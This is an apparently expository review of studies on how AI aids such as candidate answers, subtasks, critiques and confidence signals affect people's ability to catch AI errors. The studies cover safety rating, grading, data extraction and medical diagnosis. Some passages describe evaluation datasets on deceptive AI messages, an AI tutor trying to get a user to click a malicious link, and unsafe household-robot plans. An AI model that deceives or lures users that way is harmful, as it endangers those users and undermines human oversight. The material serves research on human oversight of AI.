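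With *candidate answers*, the aid lists two or three possible answers with a short reason for each, and the person chooses. The full answer may be on the list, but the aid doesn't mark it. With *subtasks*, the aid splits the question into smaller ones, answers those where its confidence is high and leaves the rest to the person. Each filled-in subtask is a full answer to a small question. A *critique* describes a flaw in the output, so it is a named check and usually also a location hint.

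### Two candidates when the model is unsure

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested candidate answers and subtasks on questions where help from people should matter most. They gave GPT-5-mini questions about science, facts, long stories and deceptive AI behaviour, and selected the ones it was least confident about. In the main comparison, crowd workers answered 122 of these questions with no help, with the model's two most likely answers, or by completing subtasks.

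| Help | Accuracy when the model was right (46 questions) | Accuracy when the model was wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two candidates | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Showing people two candidate answers raised their overall accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The gain was significant only on questions the model got right. When the model was wrong, people adopted its suggestion 61% of the time, and 22.0% of those answers were right, presumably because the second candidate was sometimes correct. When people rejected the suggestion on these questions, they were right 28.9% of the time.

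The candidate answers helped most when they made checking easier. Someone looking for a detail in a long story can search for a suggested answer much faster than they can reread the story. The candidate answers did harm on some tedious problems, such as long nested true-or-false expressions, that people working alone had solved by being careful. This fits the earlier finding by Vasconcelos and colleagues that people weigh the effort of checking against the ease of accepting.

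Subtasks did not help more on the questions the model got right, but they produced no overall gain either. Xu and colleagues suggest that people relied on the model less because they did not see its answers. However, they also describe a screen that showed the model's proposed answer next to each subtask. GPT-5-mini also combined all the subtask answers into the final answer, so these figures reflect the joint work of people and models more than human judgement.

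The average was flat, but results differed greatly between kinds of question. Accuracy rose from 31.7% to 49.2% on questions that required looking up several facts in turn, but fell from 36.1% to 16.7% on graduate-level science questions. On the 17 conversations in which people had to say whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, every final answer was wrong. Guessing would get about half of those right, so the final answers may not have addressed the question.

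Xu and colleagues looked at how the model had split up these conversations. In one, an AI tutor discussing gardening tried to get a user to click on a malicious link. The model divided the task into ten questions about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away, and none about the tutor's behaviour. A person could answer all ten correctly and learn nothing about the link, so a subtask works as a hint only if the aid has information about what the person is looking for.

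### Fewer corrections at the same accuracy

Later the same year, a larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), collected 35,613 judgements from 416 crowd workers on 3,957 questions. Workers judged, among other things, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, whether an AI's message was deceptive, and which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people answered each question under each condition, and the study used their most common answer.

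Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied up to three candidate answers, in random order and without its confidence in them. Gemini 3 Flash supplied the subtasks. To avoid the gardening problem, Gemini had to explain how each subtask related to the original question, and the rater reviewed the final answer.

Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% with no help to 61.7% with candidates and 64.5% with subtasks. But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with candidates on questions that Sonnet got wrong, and from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtasks on questions that Gemini got wrong. On questions the models got right, it rose by 7.3 percentage points with candidates and 11.5 with subtasks. The table converts these rates into right answers per 1,000 questions, with some rounding.

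| Questions | Number | Right with no help | Right with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Candidates** | | | |
| Sonnet wrong | 347 | 127 | 71 |
| Sonnet right | 653 | 498 | 546 |
| All | 1,000 | 625 | 617 |
| **Subtasks** | | | |
| Gemini wrong | 366 | 132 | 80 |
| Gemini right | 634 | 492 | 565 |
| All | 1,000 | 625 | 645 |

With candidate answers, raters lost 56 right answers where Sonnet was wrong and gained 48 where it was right, so the total barely changed. The losses matter more to someone who already has Sonnet's answers, because only the raters could have supplied those corrections, and Sonnet's answers were already usable on the questions where raters gained. With subtasks, the total improved, but raters still lost 52 corrections.

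This also limits how much accuracy a developer can gain by combining the two sources. A method that always picked the right answer when either Sonnet or the unassisted raters had it would be 78.0% accurate. With raters who had seen candidates, the same method could reach only about 72.4% (65.3% from Sonnet plus 7.1% from the remaining corrections). Real methods fell far short of both figures. Shi and colleagues tried many rules for routing questions by confidence, and even the best rules averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

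The losses matter most where a missed error is dangerous. Unassisted raters correctly rejected 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans for the household robot, compared with 81.2% for raters given candidate answers and 84.9% for those given subtasks. Assisted raters were better at approving safe plans, however.

### How far to trust the comparison

Shi and colleagues did not show that they assigned people to conditions at random. They ran each condition as a separate study, so the groups may have differed in skill or care. Some groups were also small. For example, all the unassisted judgements about the household robot came from only 11 people.

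But a difference in skill alone would not easily produce this pattern. Weaker raters should do worse on all questions, whereas the raters who had help did worse on questions the model got wrong and better on those it got right. The pattern also holds for individual answers, so it doesn't depend on the voting. Averaged across the eight datasets, individual accuracy on questions the model got wrong fell by 12.6 points with candidates and 10.8 with subtasks.

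It is harder to say which kind of help did more damage. Sonnet wrote all the candidates and Gemini wrote all the subtasks, so any difference could come from the method or the model. The budget did not cover testing both methods with both models.

"Wrong" here also refers to the answer each model gave separately, which was not always the answer raters saw. On two of the datasets, the models could search the web when answering separately but not when helping raters. On one of these, a set of factual questions, candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. Some of that loss probably reflects poor candidate answers, and it might shrink if the models could search while helping raters.

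Xu and colleagues found no such loss when the model was wrong. One likely reason is that they chose questions the model was unsure about, which were hard for people too. Unassisted individuals got only 19.3% of these right when the model was wrong, so they had few right answers to lose.

### Why raters didn't pick the right candidate

Raters seldom used a list of alternatives to correct a wrong first choice, even though the right answer was often on the list. When Sonnet's favourite candidate was wrong and another was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% of the time on the questions about preferred replies. Both kinds of question have two possible answers, so guessing at random would have been right about half the time.

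Shi and colleagues had hidden the ranking, so something else must have drawn raters to the top-ranked answer. They may have found the same answer plausible for the same reasons. The wording may also have revealed which answer ranked first. In one conversation, an assistant made a remark that assumed the user was male and then denied knowing the user's gender. All three unassisted raters chose the correct label, "deceptive". Sonnet's reason for the opposite answer was that the assistant "correctly states" that it lacks the information. Its reason for the correct answer began with "one could argue". Two of the three raters who saw these candidates chose the wrong one.

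Doubt did not always help. In another case, a trading agent told its manager that it had received insider tips, and the correct label was "not deceptive". All three unassisted raters got this right, but all three raters with candidate answers got it wrong, even though they were less confident than the unassisted raters.

The problem with the subtasks was that the model had usually done them already, so raters were reviewing a chain of full answers. On a dataset of questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank.

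Such a chain can look like careful reasoning while supporting only one answer. In one example, a user had asked about the bad effects of music, and raters had to say which of two replies the user preferred. One reply ended by asking about a movie. In its subtasks, Gemini noted that the user's message didn't mention a movie and concluded that the reply included an irrelevant reference. The last subtask was the original question of which reply was better overall, and Gemini had answered that too. All three raters who saw the subtasks agreed with Gemini, while all three unassisted raters chose the other reply, as the user had. The movie may have come up earlier in the conversation, which neither the raters nor Gemini had seen. The assisted raters' choice was therefore not unreasonable, but Gemini had treated the missing context as a fault in the reply.

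Showing raters only the subtasks can also hide a correct answer that the model has found. One question asked for a Danish film director born a given number of years after two other people. Gemini's final answer was correct, but raters saw only the steps. Each of the three raters started from a different filled-in fact and arrived at a different wrong director.

Neither method reliably saved time. Completion times rose considerably on some datasets, and the large increases did not consistently bring better accuracy.

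### Arguments for both answers

Xu and Shi and their colleagues compared giving people candidate answers with giving them no help, so their results don't show whether candidates are better than a single answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, came closer to that comparison, and they did randomise. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. People guessed an answer, then questioned an AI model whose direct answer was right on three of the four questions. Half of the people first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer.

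Final accuracy was 73% with the two arguments and 69% without, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 75%. But when the model's direct answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate than those who had not. They also shifted less towards the model's answer in general. Recchia and colleagues had not planned to analyse accuracy on questions the model got wrong, and each person saw only one such question, so that result needs repeating.

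This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that people corrected fewer errors when shown candidate answers. The comparison group here could ask the model for its answer directly, and most people accepted it. When the model is wrong, two arguments may be worse than no help but still better than a single answer. The arguments also differed, because Recchia and colleagues had the model defend each answer, whereas Sonnet sometimes gave only a weak reason for the candidate it favoured less. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, two opposing fact-checks neither helped nor harmed raters significantly.

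People sometimes reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which this happened. In 20 of them, the model changed its answer and argued for the right one. In 40, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. This approach depends on the model being inconsistent, so a newer model that makes the same mistake every time it is asked would give people fewer clues.

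The same researchers also reanalysed a more encouraging experiment from 2022, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to an AI model did better than either the people or the model alone. On the factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have done well mainly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers on the rest. This strategy can raise accuracy without anyone detecting an error, and it will work less well as models learn more of what people already know.

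### Critiques that name a flaw

A critique is written on the assumption that something is wrong. Here the critique is of a model's work, whereas in the blood bank it was of the person's own. The person still has to decide whether the criticism is fair, and usually has to fix the work.

Critiques vary in how much of the correction they leave to the person. In one example from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), an AI described a story as taking place in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game, which almost supplies the missing words. A critique that the answer "misdescribes the setting" would be closer to a hint.

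Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to find as many flaws as they could in short summaries. Some people worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques by an AI model, each with a score for how helpful it was likely to be, and could adopt any of them with a click. The summaries were written by the model, by people doing their best, and by people who deliberately included a subtle flaw.

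People found about 50% more flaws when they had critiques. They found the planted flaws 45% of the time, compared with 27% without critiques. They took hardly any longer, apart from the time spent writing down more flaws. Most of the additional flaws were minor, typically something the summary had left out, but people also found more of the serious ones.

With AI help, people reported more flaws per summary, and about the same share of them were real. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged whether each reported flaw was real, and accepted 71% of those reported with help and 73% of those reported without. The number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with help. The acceptance rates imply that the number of invalid ones rose too, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39. People mostly used the AI critiques unchanged or ignored them, and edited only 15.3% of those they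 adopted.

An invalid critique can lead people to judge a good output flawed, whereas a wrong candidate answer can lead them to miss an error. Critiques may therefore raise both the correction rate and the spoiling rate in the accuracy formula. The test with planted flaws can't measure the spoiling rate, because every summary in it had a flaw. If it had included flawless summaries, the design would have encouraged false alarms, since the model had to produce a critique even when there was nothing to criticise.

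Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could detect poor answers without being able to explain what was wrong with them. An aid that reports only the flaws it can describe may therefore omit some useful warnings. In those cases, it could flag the answer without giving an explanation.

### Bugs found and bugs invented

In 2022, people still wrote more helpful critiques than the model did, but two years later another OpenAI team reported the reverse for computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. For most of the training material, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code. Knowing which bugs a good critique should mention made it easier to rank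 them fairly.

The human reviewers were contractors OpenAI used to train its models. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per piece of code. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the AI critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to people writing shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent to people not knowing particular software libraries. They expected that some people could do better than these contractors.

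CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones, the same trade-off as with highlighting tools. The team could adjust the length to catch more real bugs or to report fewer invented ones.

In a further test, reviewers could keep, edit, delete or add to CriticGPT's comments. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, but seldom added any. These teams of reviewers and CriticGPT found about as many real bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones. They also wrote more comprehensive critiques than reviewers working alone.

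The person's main contribution was to reject false criticisms, which people seem to do better than rejecting wrong answers. This is possibly because a comment on a quoted line of code is a narrow claim that the reviewer can test by reading or running the code, while a wrong candidate answer gives people less to test. This explanation is only a guess, because the tasks and the people differed in many other ways.

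These two studies show that critiques help people notice and find errors, but neither measured how often people corrected them. People wrote critiques and did not have to repair the summary or the code, and nobody received a corrected version for comparison.

### Research that confirms a wrong answer

A person who doubts an AI's answer can also look it up, and an aid can suggest what to look for. In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each over several weeks, on much the same subjects as before. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning. The answers were right 75% of the time, and participants knew that they were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes per question searching the web without using AI. A random half also received a list of questions to research that GPT-4 had written to help them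 check its answer.

These research questions are close to pure hints. For example, when a Lojban translation depended on the word for "cry", the first question on the list was what exactly that word meant. Final accuracy was 73% with the questions and 74% without them, which was not a significant difference. Subject experts thought that only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert to something useful, which may largely explain why they didn't improve accuracy.

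Among the first 67 people, those with the questions did slightly worse, a statistically significant difference. That difference disappeared in the second group, who earned $15 for every correct answer and had different instructions. The added reading may have distracted people from following up their own doubts.

More worryingly, people in both halves of the experiment became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. The bonus for correct answers did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A long answer contains many true statements, and confirming each one can make the conclusion seem more likely to be right, even though the error lies elsewhere.

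After twenty minutes of checking per question, people were therefore about as accurate as if they had accepted every answer unread. A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and another two scored 50% and 58%. Recchia and colleagues did not assign this group at random, and ten people are too few to establish much. Still, the spread suggests that seeing the answer first brought both weak and strong researchers closer to the model's accuracy.

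## Grading and annotation: when people see the error and leave it

People who notice an error, as many did in the experiments on critiques, do not always correct it. Three experiments, two on grades and ratings and one on data from company reports, looked at what people do with an output they have reason to doubt. None compared a hint with a full answer, but they help explain why people who get a good hint sometimes leave the error in place.

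### A wrong score beside a complete checklist

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work with an incorrect score of 5 out of 10. A checklist marked each of the five parts of the answer as correct or incorrect. About half the teachers saw an answer with four correct parts, for which the fair score was 8 and the 5 was too harsh, while the rest saw an answer with only one correct part, for which the fair score was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to an AI system or to a colleague. Each teacher then entered a grade.

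A teacher who entered 5 would be 3 points off. The table shows how far off teachers were on average.

| Score shown | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as an AI's | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair score 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (fair score 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Goulas and colleagues report that, for harsh scores, the remaining error was 22% larger with the AI label, after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and background. Without that adjustment, the average errors differ by 0.2 points, or about 14%. Both differences are much smaller than the error that remained with either label. Even when teachers thought a colleague had given the harsh score, they were still off by almost half of the original 3 points.

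For lenient scores, the label made no significant difference. But the confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh scores, so this result alone doesn't show that the label had no effect. Goulas and colleagues also analysed all the teachers together and report that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient scores. The study's public registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), lists a planned sample of 600 teachers and does not mention harsh and lenient scores, which is another reason to test the difference in a new study.

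### Why the checklist was not enough

The checklist was close to a full answer, since a teacher only had to count the correct parts and multiply by two to get the fair score. Entering that score took no extra effort because everyone had to type a grade anyway.

Some teachers may not have accepted that the number of correct parts determined the grade. The checklist showed which parts were right, but not that the work deserved an 8. In their comments, teachers said a grade should reflect illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances. Others may have stayed close to the 5 because it was the first number they saw, a tendency called *anchoring*. The stakes were also low, because the student was hypothetical and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey.

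The averages can't show which of these happened, because an average error of 1.5 points could mean that half of the teachers entered 8 and half left the 5, or that all of them entered 6.5. The study also had no group that graded the work without seeing a score, so some of the remaining error may come from how these teachers grade. The same three researchers have registered a follow-up, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), that includes such a group. It will also test whether adding the grading criteria and a short reason to an AI's grade helps teachers tell right grades from wrong ones.

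Goulas and colleagues propose that the AI label mattered for harsh scores because teachers took an AI's strictness as a sign of ability. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Megalokonomou said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. The evidence comes from teachers, who after grading rated the ability, responsibility, fairness and other qualities of whoever had given the 5. The researchers estimated that perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%. The two add up to more than 100% because the researchers analysed each quality separately and the ratings overlap.

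This is fairly weak support. A teacher who had just left a harsh score almost unchanged might justify that decision by rating its source as competent, and Goulas and colleagues call the analysis only suggestive. The ratings also fit the explanation poorly. On average, teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague for both harsh and lenient scores, although the gap was smaller for harsh ones. If a high opinion of the source makes teachers leave a harsh score alone, their lower opinion of the AI should have made them correct its harsh scores more than the colleague's. Goulas and colleagues nevertheless interpret the 73% as showing that the AI label raised perceived ability.

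The effect of the AI label on harsh scores was statistically significant among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, those in the humanities and those confident with technology, but not among their counterparts. This doesn't show that the effect differs between the groups, and the researchers advise caution because some of the confidence intervals overlap.

Teachers were less accurate with lenient scores than with harsh ones, regardless of who had supposedly given them. One possible reason is that correcting a lenient score means taking points away from a student. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 experienced graders to oversee an AI's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes. One grader looked for answers that the AI had given full marks, because that seemed the most efficient way to find errors, but felt bad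 about lowering students' grades. Another preferred to look for students the AI had wrongly failed, and enjoyed the work more.

### Doubting a rating without changing one's own

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) studied 12 experts with teaching experience who reviewed an AI's ratings of 12 teaching videos. The AI, also called EduPanel, rates a video from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts first rated every video on ten criteria without seeing the AI's ratings. They then saw each AI rating with its reasons, recorded how much they agreed with it, and could revise their own. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's ratings with false ones at least two points away from the original. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but didn't tell them that some errors were planted.

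The experts recorded disagreement with 44% of the 26 planted errors that the researchers counted as valid, and with 10% of the AI's correct ratings. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They caught 40% of the ratings that were too harsh and 51% of those that were too generous. This is in line with the Greek result, although there were only 17 harsh errors and 9 generous ones, and no ratings labelled as human for comparison.

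The experts revised only 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI rating. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without acting on it.

But the experts had already recorded their own ratings. An expert who had given a video a 2 and disagreed with the AI's 5 had no reason to change the 2. Keeping it corrected the AI's error, provided that the expert's rating was the one that counted. In a system where the AI's rating stands unless someone replaces it, an expert who noticed the error and changed nothing would have left it in place.

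The experts failed to catch 56% of the planted errors but revised only 21% of their ratings on those items, so most of the errors they missed did not change their ratings. Rating the video first seems to have protected them, much as forming a view before the critic commented may have helped the technologists in the blood-bank experiments. But rating first also meant that the experts had to do all the work themselves before getting any help.

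The experts also missed some of the AI's help by keeping their own ratings. In one video, the narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI pointed this out, but all 12 experts had rated the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge. On ratings without planted errors, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's ratings, though part of that gain may come from rating the videos a second time. These errors were measured against one researcher's judgement, which drew partly on the AI's comments. When the standard is instead the experts' own first ratings, combined in various ways, the gain shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.10 points.

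### When reporting an error creates work

In the Greek experiment, correcting a score took no more typing than leaving it alone, and in EduPanel the experts had already entered their own ratings. People using a hint usually have more work to do, because they must find the right value and enter it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when reporting an error creates this extra work in *Bias in the Loop*.

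They showed 2,784 US crowd workers ten tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Above each table was a value that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and workers had to say whether the value was correct. The researchers had in fact chosen the values themselves. They varied three things at random:

- Half of the workers had to type the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's. The others only had to mark it as incorrect.
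- The AI's values for the first three tables were either all right or all wrong.
- Half of the workers could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers measured performance on the other seven tables, where four of the values were wrong. Neither the quality of the first three values nor the bonus made a meaningful difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that workers were already doing their best. The last explanation fits the errors that workers missed, because more money doesn't help someone who hasn't understood the rules for what to count. Workers caught 82% of values with a mistake such as two confused digits, but only 31% of values that broke those rules.

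Workers who had to type the value rejected fewer of the AI's values and accepted more of the wrong ones. Beck and colleagues compare this to a familiar problem in surveys, where people learn to answer "no" when a "yes" brings further questions.

But these workers also rejected fewer correct values. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics. So the extra work reduced both true and false reports of errors. One reason may be that people who have to supply a better value go back to the table to look for one, and sometimes discover that the AI was right.

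Another reason is that people drop their least certain reports first. Suppose a clerk has doubts about 40 invoices. Twenty are strong doubts, which are right 90% of the time, and 20 are weak doubts, which are right 30% of the time. If reporting takes one click, the clerk reports all 40, which include 24 real errors and 16 false alarms. If each report requires finding the right value, the clerk reports only the strong doubts, which include 18 real errors and 2 false alarms. The extra work prevents 14 false alarms but leaves 6 more errors unreported. This is worthwhile if a missed error does about as much harm as a false alarm, but not if it does more than 2.3 times as much.

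Most of the values that counted in this experiment were wrong, which is unusual for software in everyday use. When nearly all values are right, there are more chances to make false reports and fewer to make real ones, so a requirement that discourages both kinds of report would probably look better. Workers who had expressed more scepticism about AI in an earlier survey were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong values, but they also rejected more right ones, so their advantage might disappear with reliable software.

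Beck and colleagues count a correction whenever a worker rejects a wrong value, even if the worker doesn't supply the right one. Their figures therefore show how often workers noticed and reported errors, not how often they fixed them. Workers who only had to mark a value as incorrect reported more errors but fixed none, so someone else would have to supply the right values.

### A ready-made value or a cheaper way to enter one's own

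Disagreeing with software can take much longer than agreeing with it. Evdokimov, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing Cost-Quality Gap in Document VLMs*, describe a platform that processes hundreds of millions of documents a year, including invoices. Confirming a value that the software had filled in took 0.3 times as long as entering it by hand, and overriding it took 1.1 times as long. At those rates, the software saves time if more than one in eight of its values is right. But overriding a value takes almost four times as long as confirming it, which gives a busy operator a reason to confirm.

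One way to narrow this gap is to offer a corrected value that the person can accept with a click. The best evidence for this comes from the debugging experiment by Eladawy and colleagues, in which correct patches helped greatly. But that result shows the value of a right answer more than the value of saving effort, and a click makes a wrong correction just as easy to accept.

Ready-made suggestions don't always save effort, either. In a small test of *voxmap-studio* (2026), a tool for marking who speaks when in a recording, people needed 761 editing steps to do the job by hand, 278 when they started from the software's draft with the uncertain passages highlighted, and 418 when the tool also recommended speaker labels. The version with highlights alone was also the most accurate.

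The other remedy is to make it easier for people to enter a value themselves. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, many of the wrong values came from the wrong row or column of a table that also contained the correct value. If workers could enter the correct value by clicking on it in the table, reporting an error would take little more effort than accepting the wrong value, and workers would still choose the value themselves. Nobody seems to have tested this.

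The closest evidence comes from *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction* (2026), in which 30 people corrected an AI's estimates of what was in a meal. With quick clarifications and a visual display of portion sizes, they needed an average of 21 clicks, compared with 44 for manual correction, and 27 of the 30 preferred the assisted version. Because the AI still took part in the assisted corrections, the study doesn't isolate the effect of easier manual entry. The click counts measure effort and don't show whether people corrected more errors.

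Beck and colleagues suggest a third possibility, in which one group of people judges the values and another corrects the ones the first group rejects. In workshops by Faas and colleagues, one group of graders also separated finding errors from fixing them in the design of its ideal interface. Using two groups removes the reason to keep quiet about an error, but the first group would lose the chance to discover, while looking for a better value, that the original was right.

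People sometimes leave an error because fixing it isn't worth the trouble. The eight users of *OmniScribble* (2026), a tool for animating sketches, often accepted imperfect AI proposals that were good enough for their purpose. That is sensible for a sketch but not for an invoice. Making corrections easier would lead people to fix more errors in both.

A ready-made value or an easier way to enter one would not have saved the Greek teachers any effort. A button offering an 8 could have helped them only by giving them a second opinion to compare with the first, and its influence would presumably have depended on whose opinion they thought it was.

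## Medicine: warnings and delays around a full answer

A doctor who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis gets a full answer. The software's designer can't easily reduce that answer to a hint, but can add a warning or delay the answer until the doctor has thought about the case. Researchers have tried both, sometimes with physicians and more often with laypeople doing simplified tasks.

### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

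In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues measured how much wrong AI advice harms the diagnoses of doctors who have learned to expect errors. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary reference sources. Half the physicians, chosen at random, got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

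Reviewers who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the planted errors, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnoses were right 90.5% of the time with error-free advice and 76.1% with the planted errors.

The loss on the three cases with errors was about 28 points if the two groups did equally well on the other three. It was probably larger among physicians who read the wrong advice, because consulting ChatGPT was voluntary and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

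Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that this shows the effect of wrong information in general, not of automation. A colleague's note containing the same mistakes might have misled the physicians just as badly. Both groups had advice from ChatGPT, so the trial can't separate the two effects. Separating them would require a third group that received the same planted errors under a human colleague's name. If that group did better than the group that received the errors under ChatGPT's name, the difference would be the effect of automation. A group with no advice would also show whether the errors made physicians do worse than they would have done alone.

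An earlier experiment with chest X-rays, *Do as AI say*, had the first of these controls. Human experts wrote all the advice, and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Physicians were significantly less accurate when the advice was wrong, whichever label it carried, which supports the objection. The label may still matter a little. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, where all the advice was correct, physicians were more accurate when it carried the AI label.

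Radiology studies also compare wrong advice with no advice. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists missed 2.7% of abnormalities without AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported no abnormality. Experience helps somewhat. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, cites an experiment by Dratsch and others in which wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. But Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a study in which a wrong AI answer with a convincing explanation lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21% while physicians' accuracy stayed steady.

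A wrong full answer does harm either way, so the objection matters more for choosing the remedy than for deciding whether to show full answers. Reminding doctors that the advice comes from a machine could help if they trust machines too much. But if any plausible mistake would mislead them, they need to know which advice to doubt.

### A traffic light beside the diagnosis

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy of that kind in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time the advice for both groups contained planted errors in three cases. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets and a confidence rating for each recommendation, shown with a red, orange or green light.

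According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light flagged how confident three AI models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) were in the recommendation. Each model rated its confidence, and the light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between. Green required all three models to be completely certain, so a good deal of correct advice may have got an orange light too.

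Physicians with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This figure combines cases with correct and incorrect advice, and different patterns could produce it. The signals might have raised scores by about 15 points where the advice was wrong and changed nothing where it was right. Or they might have raised scores by 20 points where the advice was wrong and lowered them by almost 5 where it was right, because physicians rejected good advice. In a trial where half the advice is wrong, both patterns give the same average. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the first would raise the average score by 1.5 points and the second would lower it by about 2.

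The trial also tested the accuracy statement and the light together, so either could be responsible for the result. The light seems more likely, because in earlier studies the changing confidence display that McGuirl and Sarter gave to pilots helped, while Skitka's constant "Verify" label didn't. The light may also work less well on mistakes that nobody planted, because three models can probably detect an error that a researcher inserted more easily than one that all of them would make.

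### Cognitive forcing

A designer can also change what people have to do before they accept an answer. *Cognitive forcing* means interrupting a quick decision to make the person think about it. In medicine, this can be a checklist, a pause before the diagnosis, or a requirement to rule out an alternative.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They analysed the answers of 199 people recruited online, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Each person worked under two of the study's conditions, which included these six:

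- no AI
- the AI's suggestions with an explanation
- the same, plus the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain
- the suggestions and explanation only after a click on a button
- the suggestions and explanation only after the person had given an answer, which they could then change
- the suggestions and explanation after a wait of 30 seconds

The last three are forms of cognitive forcing. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. The column for correct suggestions is calculated from the other two columns and the AI's accuracy, so it is approximate.

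| Condition | AI wrong | AI right | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 40% | 42% |
| Suggestions shown at once | 8% | 72% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 67% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. When the AI was right, forcing seems to have lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points. At these rates, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. That threshold is a rough estimate, and the difference in accuracy across all meals was not significant.

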